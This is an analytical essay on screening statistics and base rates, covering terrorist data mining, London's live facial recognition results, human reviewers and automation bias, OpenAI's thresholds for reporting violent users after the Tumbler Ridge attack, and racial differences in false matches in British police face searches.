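One reply to the base-rate argument is that a flag is useful if it raises the probability that someone is dangerous from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and the next check takes few resources.

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are plotting attacks. This base rate of 1 in 10,000 is probably much higher than the real one. A system that catches half of the plotters and flags 0.5% of everyone else will flag about 50,500 people, including 500 plotters. Spending ten minutes on each flagged person would take about 8,400 hours, or a year's work for five people. Spending 200 hours on a full investigation of each would take about 5,900 investigators a year.

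The reply is correct as far as it goes, but it depends on ten minutes being enough to tell a plotter from an innocent person. Rechecking the purchases and phone calls that caused the flag would add little, because the system has already counted them. The check has to use new evidence, such as an intelligence file. Because many plotters may not have a file, an official who finds none for 50,000 people has learned very little about any of them.

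The reply also assumes the hundredfold improvement. That figure is a likelihood ratio, and measuring it requires a true positive rate, which is hard to estimate with so few known attackers. If the real ratio is 10, a flag raises the probability to only 1 in 1,000.

The base rate may also be much lower. With 10 plotters in the country instead of 1,000, the same system would still flag about 50,000 people but would catch only five plotters, so officials would look into the private lives of 10,000 innocent people for each plotter caught. That could still be worth the staff time if the quick check were reliable, but the innocent people investigated might not find it acceptable.

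### When a miss would be a catastrophe

The other common reply is that a missed attack could kill thousands of people, which justifies acting on very weak evidence. Weighing the harms of the two errors supports this. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold for investigating someone is a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

In the example with 1,000 plotters, though, the average adult already has a 1 in 10,000 probability of being one. Even people the system did not flag have a probability of about 1 in 20,000. Under the rule, the agency would therefore investigate everybody and would not need a data-mining system.

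The calculation goes wrong partly because it assumes that an investigation always prevents the attack. If investigations stop only one plotter in ten, the expected benefit is a tenth as large and the threshold rises to about 1 in 10,000. The calculation may also underestimate the cost of a needless investigation, if it counts the investigators' wages but not the effect on a person who loses a job or a visa.

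A shortage of staff is a more basic problem. If the agency can carry out only 1,000 full investigations a year, lowering the threshold further will not increase that number. The agency would reach about 10 plotters if it picked 1,000 people at random from the 50,500 flagged, and about 120 if it picked those with the highest scores, assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

Once staff are the limit, the horror of an attack no longer helps to decide whom to investigate, because it is equally bad to miss a plotter whom the computer flagged and one whom a neighbour reported. The agency should simply put its hours where they are likeliest to stop an attack. With 1,000 plotters in the country, about one in eight of the top-scoring 1,000 people would be a plotter, so they should come before a tip that has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. With 10 plotters, the figure would be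 about one in 800, and the tip should come first. (A catastrophic risk is a good argument for hiring more investigators, but they too should start with the best leads.)

Jonas and Harper's conclusion therefore has more support than the base-rate argument alone provides. A search with a precision of 1% could be worth having, but nobody can know that a system has reached even 1% without enough known terrorists to test it on. Their conclusion would weaken if agencies found a distinctive sign of planning that they could test on many past plots.

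### London's face recognition record

London's Metropolitan Police also use live face recognition to search large crowds for a few people. In an early deployment on 27 February 2020, cameras at Oxford Circus scanned 8,600 faces against a list of almost 7,300 people and produced eight alerts. Seven were wrong, and officers questioned five innocent people as a result, according to The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London*.

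The force's later results are very different:

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | As a share of faces | As a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| Oxford Circus, January 2022 | 12,120 | 11 | 1 | 0.008% | 9% |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3.1 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| London, January to August 2026 | 4.0 million | 2,372 | 13 | 0.0003% | 0.55% |

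The 2022 figures come from Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus*. For 2024–25, the number of alerts, from 203 deployments, comes from Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, and the number of false alerts comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The 2026 totals are sums of the 240 entries for those months in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). A few entries don't quite add up, but the discrepancies are too small to matter.

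The police prefer to quote false alerts as a share of faces scanned. That figure would have looked good even in 2020, when the cameras correctly ignored more than 99.9% of passers-by. The share of alerts that are false shows how much the system has improved. In 2020, a person the cameras picked out was probably not on the list. In 2024–25, about 207 alerts were right for each one that was wrong.

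The base-rate formula explains why such broad screening flagged so few people by mistake. In 2024–25, about one face in 1,500 set off a correct alert, and one in 310,000 set off a false one. If the software recognised 80% of the listed people who walked past, then about one passer-by in 1,200 was on the list. The false positive rate was about 260 times lower than that share. With the false positive rate from Oxford Circus in 2020, the same crowds would have produced about 2,500 false alerts, and 55% of all alerts would have been wrong.

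At the 2024–25 error rates, most face recognition alerts would be right if more than about one in 250,000 passers-by were on the watchlist. The two bell curves for face recognition are more than 5 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.8 for the polygraph. The police have a photograph of each person they want, and few strangers look enough like it to set off an alert. A polygraph examiner has to infer lying from bodily signs that ordinary nervousness also produces, and data miners have to recognise people nobody has identified yet.

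London's record therefore refutes the claim that mass screening always flags mostly innocent people, but it doesn't refute Jonas and Harper. Looking for named suspects is roughly what they wanted agencies to do, although they were writing about databases, not street cameras.

Two other trials show how much the results depend on who walks past the cameras. In Croydon, south London, police fixed cameras to lampposts for 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed them, and police made 173 arrests and had one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). The British Transport Police, which covers the railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations but made no arrests from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results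 from rail trial*. Its only alert in 18 deployments was false, according to Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*.

The two systems had almost the same false positive rate, yet every alert in the railway trial was wrong. At the Metropolitan Police's 2026 alert rate, half a million faces would have produced about 300 alerts. Hardly anyone on the railway watchlist may have come through the stations, or the cameras may have missed those who did. The totals fit either explanation. Wanted people might also have stayed away, but Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, told Carter that if police set out to catch people, they succeed only if they catch them. The trial cost £320,786, and the force has extended it to Underground stations for another four months.

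### How much came from the threshold

The false positive rate could have fallen because the software improved or because the Metropolitan Police raised the threshold. The force sets the threshold at 0.6 or higher, typically 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Every deployment in the 2026 record used 0.64.

A fair comparison must account for the length of the watchlist, since each extra picture adds a chance of a false match. In 2020, the system compared 8,600 faces with almost 7,300 people, which is about 63 million comparisons for seven false alerts. In the first eight months of 2026, it compared 4.0 million faces with about 17,700 people on average. The National Physical Laboratory's test, described earlier, provides two points in between. It used the software listed as current on the Metropolitan Police's web pages.

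| | Comparisons for each false alert |
|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 9 million |
| Laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.60 | 70 million |
| Laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.62 | 360 million |
| London, January to August 2026, at 0.64 | 5.4 billion |

The rate of false alerts per comparison fell by a factor of about 600 between 2020 and 2026. The rate was about 75 times lower on the streets, at a threshold of 0.64, than in the test at 0.60. If the threshold explains all of that difference, and if the 2020 deployment also used about 0.6, then only the remaining factor of eight could be due to better software.

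This probably overstates the threshold's effect, because the test and the streets differed in other ways, such as lighting and the people involved. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 made false alerts five times rarer. Another increase of 0.02 might make them five times rarer again, or 25 times rarer in total. The software, the cameras and everything else would then account for the remaining factor of 24. So if the assumption about 2020 is right, the threshold made false alerts between 25 and 75 times rarer, and the other changes made them between 8 and 24 times rarer.

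Neither range is precise, because the 2020 rate comes from seven false alerts on one day and the rate in the test at 0.60 comes from a handful of people. The assumption about the 2020 threshold matters even more. If the police were already using 0.64, none of the improvement came from changing the threshold. Running the old and new software on the same footage at several thresholds would show how much of the improvement came from that change.

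The effect of the present threshold is easier to estimate. At 0.60 rather than 0.64, the 2026 deployments would have produced roughly 1,000 false alerts instead of 13. The true positive rate in the test fell from 85% to 82% between 0.60 and 0.62. If it falls by another three points by 0.64, the lower threshold would also have added about 180 correct alerts, or one for every five or six extra false alerts. The higher threshold is therefore the better choice unless missing someone on the list is at least five or six times as bad as wrongly flagging a passer-by.

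Finding a man wanted for rape surely justifies some false alerts, but finding someone the police only want to check on may not. A police force could in principle use a lower threshold for the most dangerous people on its list. Since they are a small part of the list, this would add relatively few false alerts.

### What the alert counts leave out

The deployment record counts only alerts, so it omits wanted people who walk past without setting one off. If the software caught 80% of the listed people who passed in 2024–25, it missed about 500. If it caught only 60%, because people in real crowds look down or wear hats, it missed nearly 1,400. The published results are consistent with both rates, but the police could narrow the range by putting volunteers on the watchlist and having them walk through the crowd, as the laboratory did in its test.

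Some of the alerts that the police count as true are also uncertain. The Metropolitan Police record for January to August 2026 lists 37 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all 37 were wrong, there would be 50 false alerts instead of 13, and the share of alerts that were false would rise from 0.55% to 2.1%, which is still low but almost four times the official rate.

The harm from a false alert is not always small. Of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25, officers let four walk on and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, according to the Metropolitan Police. But officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert in February 2024, South West Londoner reports. They asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. Thompson called the stop "intimidating" and "aggressive" in an interview quoted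 in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the police's use of facial recognition in court and lost.

Critics also dispute the value of correct alerts. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged in 2024–25 were not wanted for arrest. The arrest figures are consistent with this, since 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests (46%). In the first eight months of 2026, 2,372 alerts led to 1,230 arrests (52%). The watchlist includes people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers stop to check that they are obeying the conditions.

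Police find offences in some of those stops but not in others. In July 2025, officers in Lewisham stopped a registered sex offender after an alert and found that he was hiding his browsing history in breach of a court order. He was jailed for 20 months for the breach. At the Notting Hill Carnival that August, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

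The system's precision in 2024–25 was 99.5% if a target is anyone on the watchlist, but 46% if a target is someone the police then arrest. The police can defend the first definition, because the software is designed to recognise faces and people under court orders can expect some checks. But a force could keep precision by that definition high while adding to the watchlist thousands of people whom it has little reason to stop. To judge whether the deployments are worthwhile, we need to know who is on the list and why, which the number of false alerts does not show.

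These figures also exclude searches of the Police National Database, in which police look for a match to a picture of an unknown suspect. Fewer false alerts would not satisfy Big Brother Watch, which regards scanning more than three million faces a year as mass surveillance even when nearly all of them trigger no alert.

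## What happens after a flag

The harm a false flag does depends mostly on how people respond to it, and they usually have a chance to catch the mistake before they act. In London, police officers have let some wrongly flagged people walk on and held another for half an hour.

### Testing again

Suppose a million people include 100 targets, and a first test catches 90% of the targets and flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 targets and 9,999 innocent people. A second test of those flagged, with the same error rates but using unrelated evidence, flags 81 of the targets and about 100 of the innocent people. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%.

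The improvement is much smaller if the tests tend to make the same mistakes. If the second test repeats 20% of the first one's false flags, perhaps because both draw on the same records, 81 targets and about 2,000 innocent people remain flagged, and precision is only 3.9%. As with any overlapping evidence, the improvement depends on the second flag's likelihood ratio among people the first test has already flagged, which the overlap cuts from 0.9/0.01 = 90 to 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

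An ordinary trial of the second test could easily miss this. The test might still flag 1% of all 999,900 innocent people, including the 2,000 whom the first test also flagged and about 8,000 others. A trial on random members of the public would then correctly measure a false positive rate of 1%, even though the rate among the people who will actually take the test is 20%. Developers should therefore try out a second test on people whom the first test wrongly flagged.

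| Second test | Targets left | Innocent people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The first test again, on the same data | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1% false positives, but repeats 20% of the first test's | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |
| 5% false positives, unrelated evidence | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| 1% false positives, unrelated evidence | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The second test should be the one that best separates targets from innocent people among those already flagged. A fairly crude test can be the better choice if it uses new evidence. In the table, the test with a 5% false positive rate does much better than the one with a 1% rate that has the same weaknesses as the first test.

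Requiring two flags misses nine of the 90 targets. An operator who cannot accept that could act on a flag from either test, which would catch 99 targets but also flag about 19,900 innocent people. This makes sense when the action is mild, but a harsh action is better reserved for people with both flags. When both are required, the order of the tests doesn't affect who gets two flags, so the cheaper or less intrusive test should normally go first. If the second test costs $100 a person, giving it to the 10,089 people flagged by the first costs about $1 million, compared with $100 million for testing everyone.

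### What human reviewers miss

The second test is often a review by a person. In the example, a reviewer checking the first test's flags will see one target in every 112 cases, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. When half the displays contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one display in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

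Some of these misses may have been mistaken keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suggested that people who keep answering "no" get into a rhythm and notice a target just after pressing the key. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let people searching X-ray images of luggage do the same, many of the extra misses remained.

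The effect also occurs among professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during screening, but 12% in a test that included the same cases and in which half the mammograms showed cancer.

When targets are rare, reviewers seem to demand stronger evidence before saying "yes", rather than lose the ability to tell targets from other cases. In further luggage experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people looking for rare targets also raised fewer false alarms, which is consistent with a stricter cutoff. Some increase in strictness is reasonable when targets are rarer. But the reviewer's own cutoff may be far from the one that the consequences of the two errors justify, and the operator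 may not know that it has moved.

Lowering the first test's threshold can therefore reduce the number of targets found. Suppose a strict threshold sends a reviewer 800 cases, 80 of them targets, and a lenient one sends 9,000 cases, 90 of them targets. If the reviewer misses targets at the rates that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured, they will find 67 targets under the strict threshold and 63 under the lenient one, which requires reviewing more than ten times as many cases. Those exact rates are unlikely to hold for someone reading bank records or conversations, but a developer is probably wrong to assume that reviewers will perform equally well at any threshold.

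Operators can add known targets to the queue, as airports do by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. This makes targets less rare for the people looking and lets operators measure how many targets screeners miss. In the 2007 experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback also kept people's cutoffs lower when they went back to searching for rare ones.

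### Ignoring the machine and obeying it

Reviewers also adjust to how often the system has been right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people a task and interrupted it with alarms, only some of which were genuine. About 90% of participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were genuine, responding to about a quarter of them when a quarter were genuine. This is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. Someone who answers a random quarter of them will catch about a quarter of the emergencies, and if one alarm is worth answering, the others are too.

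Outside the laboratory, the evidence for a cry-wolf effect is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people for each standard deviation increase in the share of an area's recent warnings that had been false. Places with many false warnings may differ in other ways, though the study adjusted for several of them. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found no sign that false alerts led air traffic controllers to ignore true ones, although nearly half of the collision alerts were false. Controllers can check an alert against the radar screen within seconds, which may be why they kept responding.

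People rely too heavily on a system that is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Many also followed the computer's wrong instructions when the gauges contradicted it.

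Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

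As a screening system improves, its reviewers get less practice in overruling it. London's live face recognition produced about one false alert every 20 deployments in 2024–25. An officer could work on many deployments without ever meeting a wrongly flagged person, and the first one who objects will sound much like the correctly flagged people who objected before. It probably helps if reviewers write down their own view before they see the system's result, and note which of their reasons don't depend on it.

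### Face searches treated as evidence

British police also use face recognition after a crime to try to identify an unknown person in a picture, such as one from a security camera. Software compares the picture with police photographs of people who were arrested. A trained operator looks at the most similar faces and passes any match to the investigating officer, who should weigh it with the other evidence.

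The authorities have cited these human checks in defending the system. After laboratory tests found bias in the search software, the official *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* expressed confidence that training and established working practices protected the public from this bias. It also announced a request for an inspection by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, the police watchdog for England and Wales.

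The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the checks did not always happen. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found people searching with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces.

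These findings show that the failure occurs but not how common it is, because "some" and "a small number" are not rates. Even an uncommon failure matters with this many searches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 291,341, so a lapse in one search in 1,000 would mean about 290 lapses.

The legal distinction between intelligence and evidence has a basis in arithmetic. Suppose that in 100 searches the operator correctly identifies the suspect 36 times, picks out a lookalike 11 times, and finds no match 53 times. The lookalikes are often chosen because the suspect has never been arrested and so isn't in the database. A match is then right 77% of the time, which is high enough to justify investigating someone but far too low to justify arresting them without an investigation.

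CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, advises police to look for other evidence, such as the person's whereabouts or another link to the scene, and to get a second trained opinion on the match. Evidence of whereabouts can be much more useful than the second opinion. Suppose 90% of correctly identified people were in the right town that day, against 5% of lookalikes, who could live anywhere in the country. Finding that the person was there then raises the probability of a correct match from 77% to 98%. A second operator looks at the same two photographs that may have misled the first, and might agree with 90% of correct matches and 60% of wrong ones, in which case agreement raises the probability only from 77% to 83%.

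Operators don't reliably correct the software's mistakes. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of similar faces that passport software had picked out. These were the hardest comparisons in the database, because the software had already removed the easy ones. Volunteers made the wrong decision on more than half of the lists of adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though specialist face examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

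### A threshold for each response

An operator who can respond in several ways needs several thresholds. For example, a chatbot company that finds a worrying conversation could keep watching the account, ban the user or report the user to the police. Being reported to the police by mistake is much worse for an innocent user than being watched.

Let L be the harm of an attack, h the harm that a response does to an innocent user and s the share of attacks it prevents. If the probability that the user will attack is p, the response has an expected cost of (1 − p)h + p(1 − s)L. Moving from a milder response (h₁, s₁) to a harsher one (h₂, s₂) is worthwhile when

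p / (1 − p) > (h₂ − h₁) / [(s₂ − s₁)L].

Here are the thresholds for some invented values, with the harm of an attack set at 1,000,000:

| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Attacks prevented | Use when the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | 1 | 2% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Ban the user | 20 | 5% | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ban the user and tell the police | 1,000 | 40% | 1 in 360 |

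If a police report were the only response, its threshold would be about 1 in 400, and the company would do nothing about anyone below that. Milder options let the company act on weaker evidence without reporting more people to the police.

A company should skip a response that achieves too little. If a ban prevented 2.1% of attacks instead of 5%, it would prevent hardly more than watching does, and its threshold would be about 1 in 54. The company should then go straight from watching to reporting, at least if prevention is the only aim. It may also ban people simply because it doesn't want its product to help them. A ban can even make prevention harder, because it cuts off the new evidence that watching the account produces and a second test needs, while the user moves to another account or another company's chatbot.

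OpenAI has a range of such responses for ChatGPT. When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT points them to professional help and the company does not call the police, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. In October 2026, the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and that it might pause the account of someone whose conversations keep ending this way. Since July, it has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. A crime novelist whose conversation is ended by mistake loses a few minutes, so the company can accept fairly frequent errors when ending conversations.

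### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence against others. Automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff read them in context. Staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban.

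In June 2025 an account went through an earlier version of this procedure. The automated system flagged it, and staff reviewed it and banned it, but they did not refer it to the police. On 10 February 2026 its user, who was 18, killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. (Ali, in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, gives these figures.)

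Two weeks later, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that staff had not seen "credible and imminent planning", so the case did not meet the company's threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the wording OpenAI had at one time published for its threshold, "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

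The company has since loosened its criteria, which now allow for the possibility that someone planning violence will not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with mental health, behavioural and police experts several months before the letter, and that it would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

Requiring all three details (a target, a means and a time) would miss some real planners. If 50% of real planners mention a target, 60% a means and 30% a time, and these are independent, only 9% mention all three. In practice the details probably occur together, so the share would be higher, but it could not exceed 30%. Mentioning all three also doesn't prove much by itself, because a thriller writer asking for help with a plot might do the same.

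The attack came about eight months after the ban, so staff may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. A rule that requires imminence will exclude people who plan far ahead, however likely they are to attack. OpenAI has kept the word "imminent", so reviewers have to decide how much flexibility the new criteria give them.

A more sensitive automated system would not have changed the decision in June, because the existing one had already found the account. That decision depended on the last threshold, the one for telling the police. Later, however, OpenAI's automated system for catching banned users who return failed to find the user's second ChatGPT account. The company discovered it only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary promised to improve the system for catching returning users and to reassess the automated thresholds periodically.

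More flags would also give the reviewers more work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. If a team like that has to read ten times as many conversations, it will read them later or less carefully, and the experiments on rare targets suggest it will also miss more of the dangerous ones.

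British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, claiming that the company should have warned the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that no court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Without the chat history, outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was in June 2025.

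### More than 200 referrals, out of what?

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not report the number of users or conversations, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

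The figure does put an upper limit on the share of users wrongly reported. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, according to O'Leary's letter. If there are 500 million, then even if all 200 referrals were mistakes, OpenAI wrongly reported only one user in 2.5 million that quarter.

But the figure is compatible with almost any precision and any true positive rate. Suppose 25 users were planning violence and 20 of them were among the 200 people reported. OpenAI would then have caught 80% of the planners, but nine in ten reports would have been false. If instead 1,800 users were planning violence and 180 of them were reported, nine in ten reports would have been right, but the company would have missed 90% of the planners. It might need a higher threshold for going to the police in the first case and a lower one in the second.

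Two hundred is a small number compared with OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 of those to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and software can recognise known images. With violence, staff have to infer from someone's words what that person will do. The comparison is little help in judging which threshold is better, but it shows that the company can publish exact counts of what it reports.

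OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about the arrest of a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and objects that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

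This case may have saved a child's life, or an innocent man may have lost two months of freedom. Either way, it is not one of the 200 referrals, because that figure starts in July and 54 days before 13 August is 20 June. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, it has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of bans.

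### Should the company report more people?

One argument for a lower threshold is that an attack can kill many people, while a visit from the police, however frightening, usually doesn't kill anyone. A referral also leads to a better kind of second test, because the police can look up information that wasn't in the conversation, such as whether someone owns guns or has threatened people before. They may be able to clear most people without visiting them. And 200 referrals a quarter, spread over many countries, can hardly have overwhelmed the police.

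However, the company cannot control what the police do with a report. In the Brazilian case, the report passed through two agencies in two countries before anyone acted on it. Some forces will make a quiet check, and others will send armed officers to the home of a person who may be in the middle of a mental health crisis. If more of the reports are wrong, the police may also start to dismiss all of them, including the accurate ones. People who fear being reported may stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, and it then can't calm them down or direct them to help, while those who intend to attack someone can use a different chatbot.

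The balance between these considerations depends heavily on what share of the extra people referred under a lower threshold would otherwise attack, a figure OpenAI has not published. Suppose a lower threshold would add 2,000 referrals a quarter, and the police stop 40% of the attackers they hear about. If one in 200 of the extra people would otherwise attack, the change prevents four attacks a quarter, with about 500 innocent people reported for each, which many would accept. If it is one in 20,000, the change prevents one attack roughly every six years, with about 50,000 innocent people reported for each. The people just below the present threshold are also less dangerous on average than those above it, so even a good record for the first 200 referrals would not show that the next 2,000 are worthwhile.

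We can't get that number from Tumbler Ridge. The banned user who went on to kill is widely known, but there might be ten or 10,000 little-known banned users who wrote similar things and harmed no one. Even the best available threshold will sometimes miss an attacker, unless the company reports everyone. Under the invented costs above, the company should not report users with a 1 in 720 chance of attacking, but about five out of every 3,600 such users would attack.

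Even a count of similar users would leave the rate of attackers among them very uncertain. If 1,000 users had comparable conversations and only one was an attacker, the usual 95% interval for that rate would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The police threshold in the table, 1 in 360, is inside that range. The estimate is also probably too high, because people looked for similar users only after an attack.

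A single miss can still reveal a defect in the procedure. If reviewers dismissed the account because it named no target, and attackers seldom name one, the criterion was bad wherever the threshold should be. Reviewers can fix that by weighing the same evidence better, which need not mean reporting many more people. The case also shows that a ban doesn't reliably stop someone from using ChatGPT, but it can't show whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented an attack in February 2026.

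OpenAI could learn much more from its own records. It could have reviewers who don't know the outcomes apply the old and new criteria to every account it banned for violence in 2025, then count how many more people it would have referred to the police under the new ones. Following up a sample of those people would be harder, since the company would need help from the police and would be intruding on people who are mostly harmless. It could at least ask the agencies that received the 200 referrals how many involved a real threat.

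## When one threshold treats groups differently

An overall false positive rate is an average, so it can be low even when one group's rate is high. British police have had this problem with the searches described earlier, in which software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and the software returns those with a similarity score above a threshold.

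### Testing the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of a test commissioned by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Each search compared a picture of one of 401 volunteers with a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Asian, Black and white men and women each made up a sixth of the custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained another picture of the volunteer. In 3,914 others it did not, so any face the software returned was a mistake. The false positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one face.

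With no threshold at all, the software ranked the right face first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. Large differences between groups appeared in the searches for people who were not in the database:

| Threshold | False positives: Black | Asian | White | True positives: Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.1% |
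| 0.80 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.9% | 97.9% | 91.3% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

The gap is real, but its size at a threshold of 0.80 is uncertain. The white rate's standard error is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that the rate comes from a single mistaken search. So the ratio of about 140 between the Black and white rates could easily have been half or double that. The Black rate was about 4 times the white rate at 0.70 and about 10 times at 0.75, and there were many more mistakes at both of those thresholds.

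Police searches also differ from the test. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp, while a detective may have only a blurred frame from a security camera. The police database is about 100 times larger, so it contains many more lookalikes, and false positive rates at the same threshold should be much higher. Its mix of people also differs. If it matches the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory uses, it has about 30 times as many Black faces as the test database and about 260 times as many white ones. Most wrong matches are between people of the same group, so these increases would probably raise the false positive rates for both groups and narrow the ratio between them.

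A false positive harms the person in the database whose face comes back, who may become a suspect, not the person in the detective's picture. When the laboratory reweighted its searches to match arrest figures, with the threshold at 0.70, Black women accounted for 1% of arrests but 9% of the wrong faces ranked first, and Asian men for 7% of arrests but 27% of those faces.

### A month at the higher threshold

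Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. This significantly reduced the bias, according to the council's documents, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the order the following month.

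The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the threshold now in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that, at the police's setting, the software returns the right face in over 99% of searches when that face is in the database. In the test, the software achieved that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences in false positives are large.

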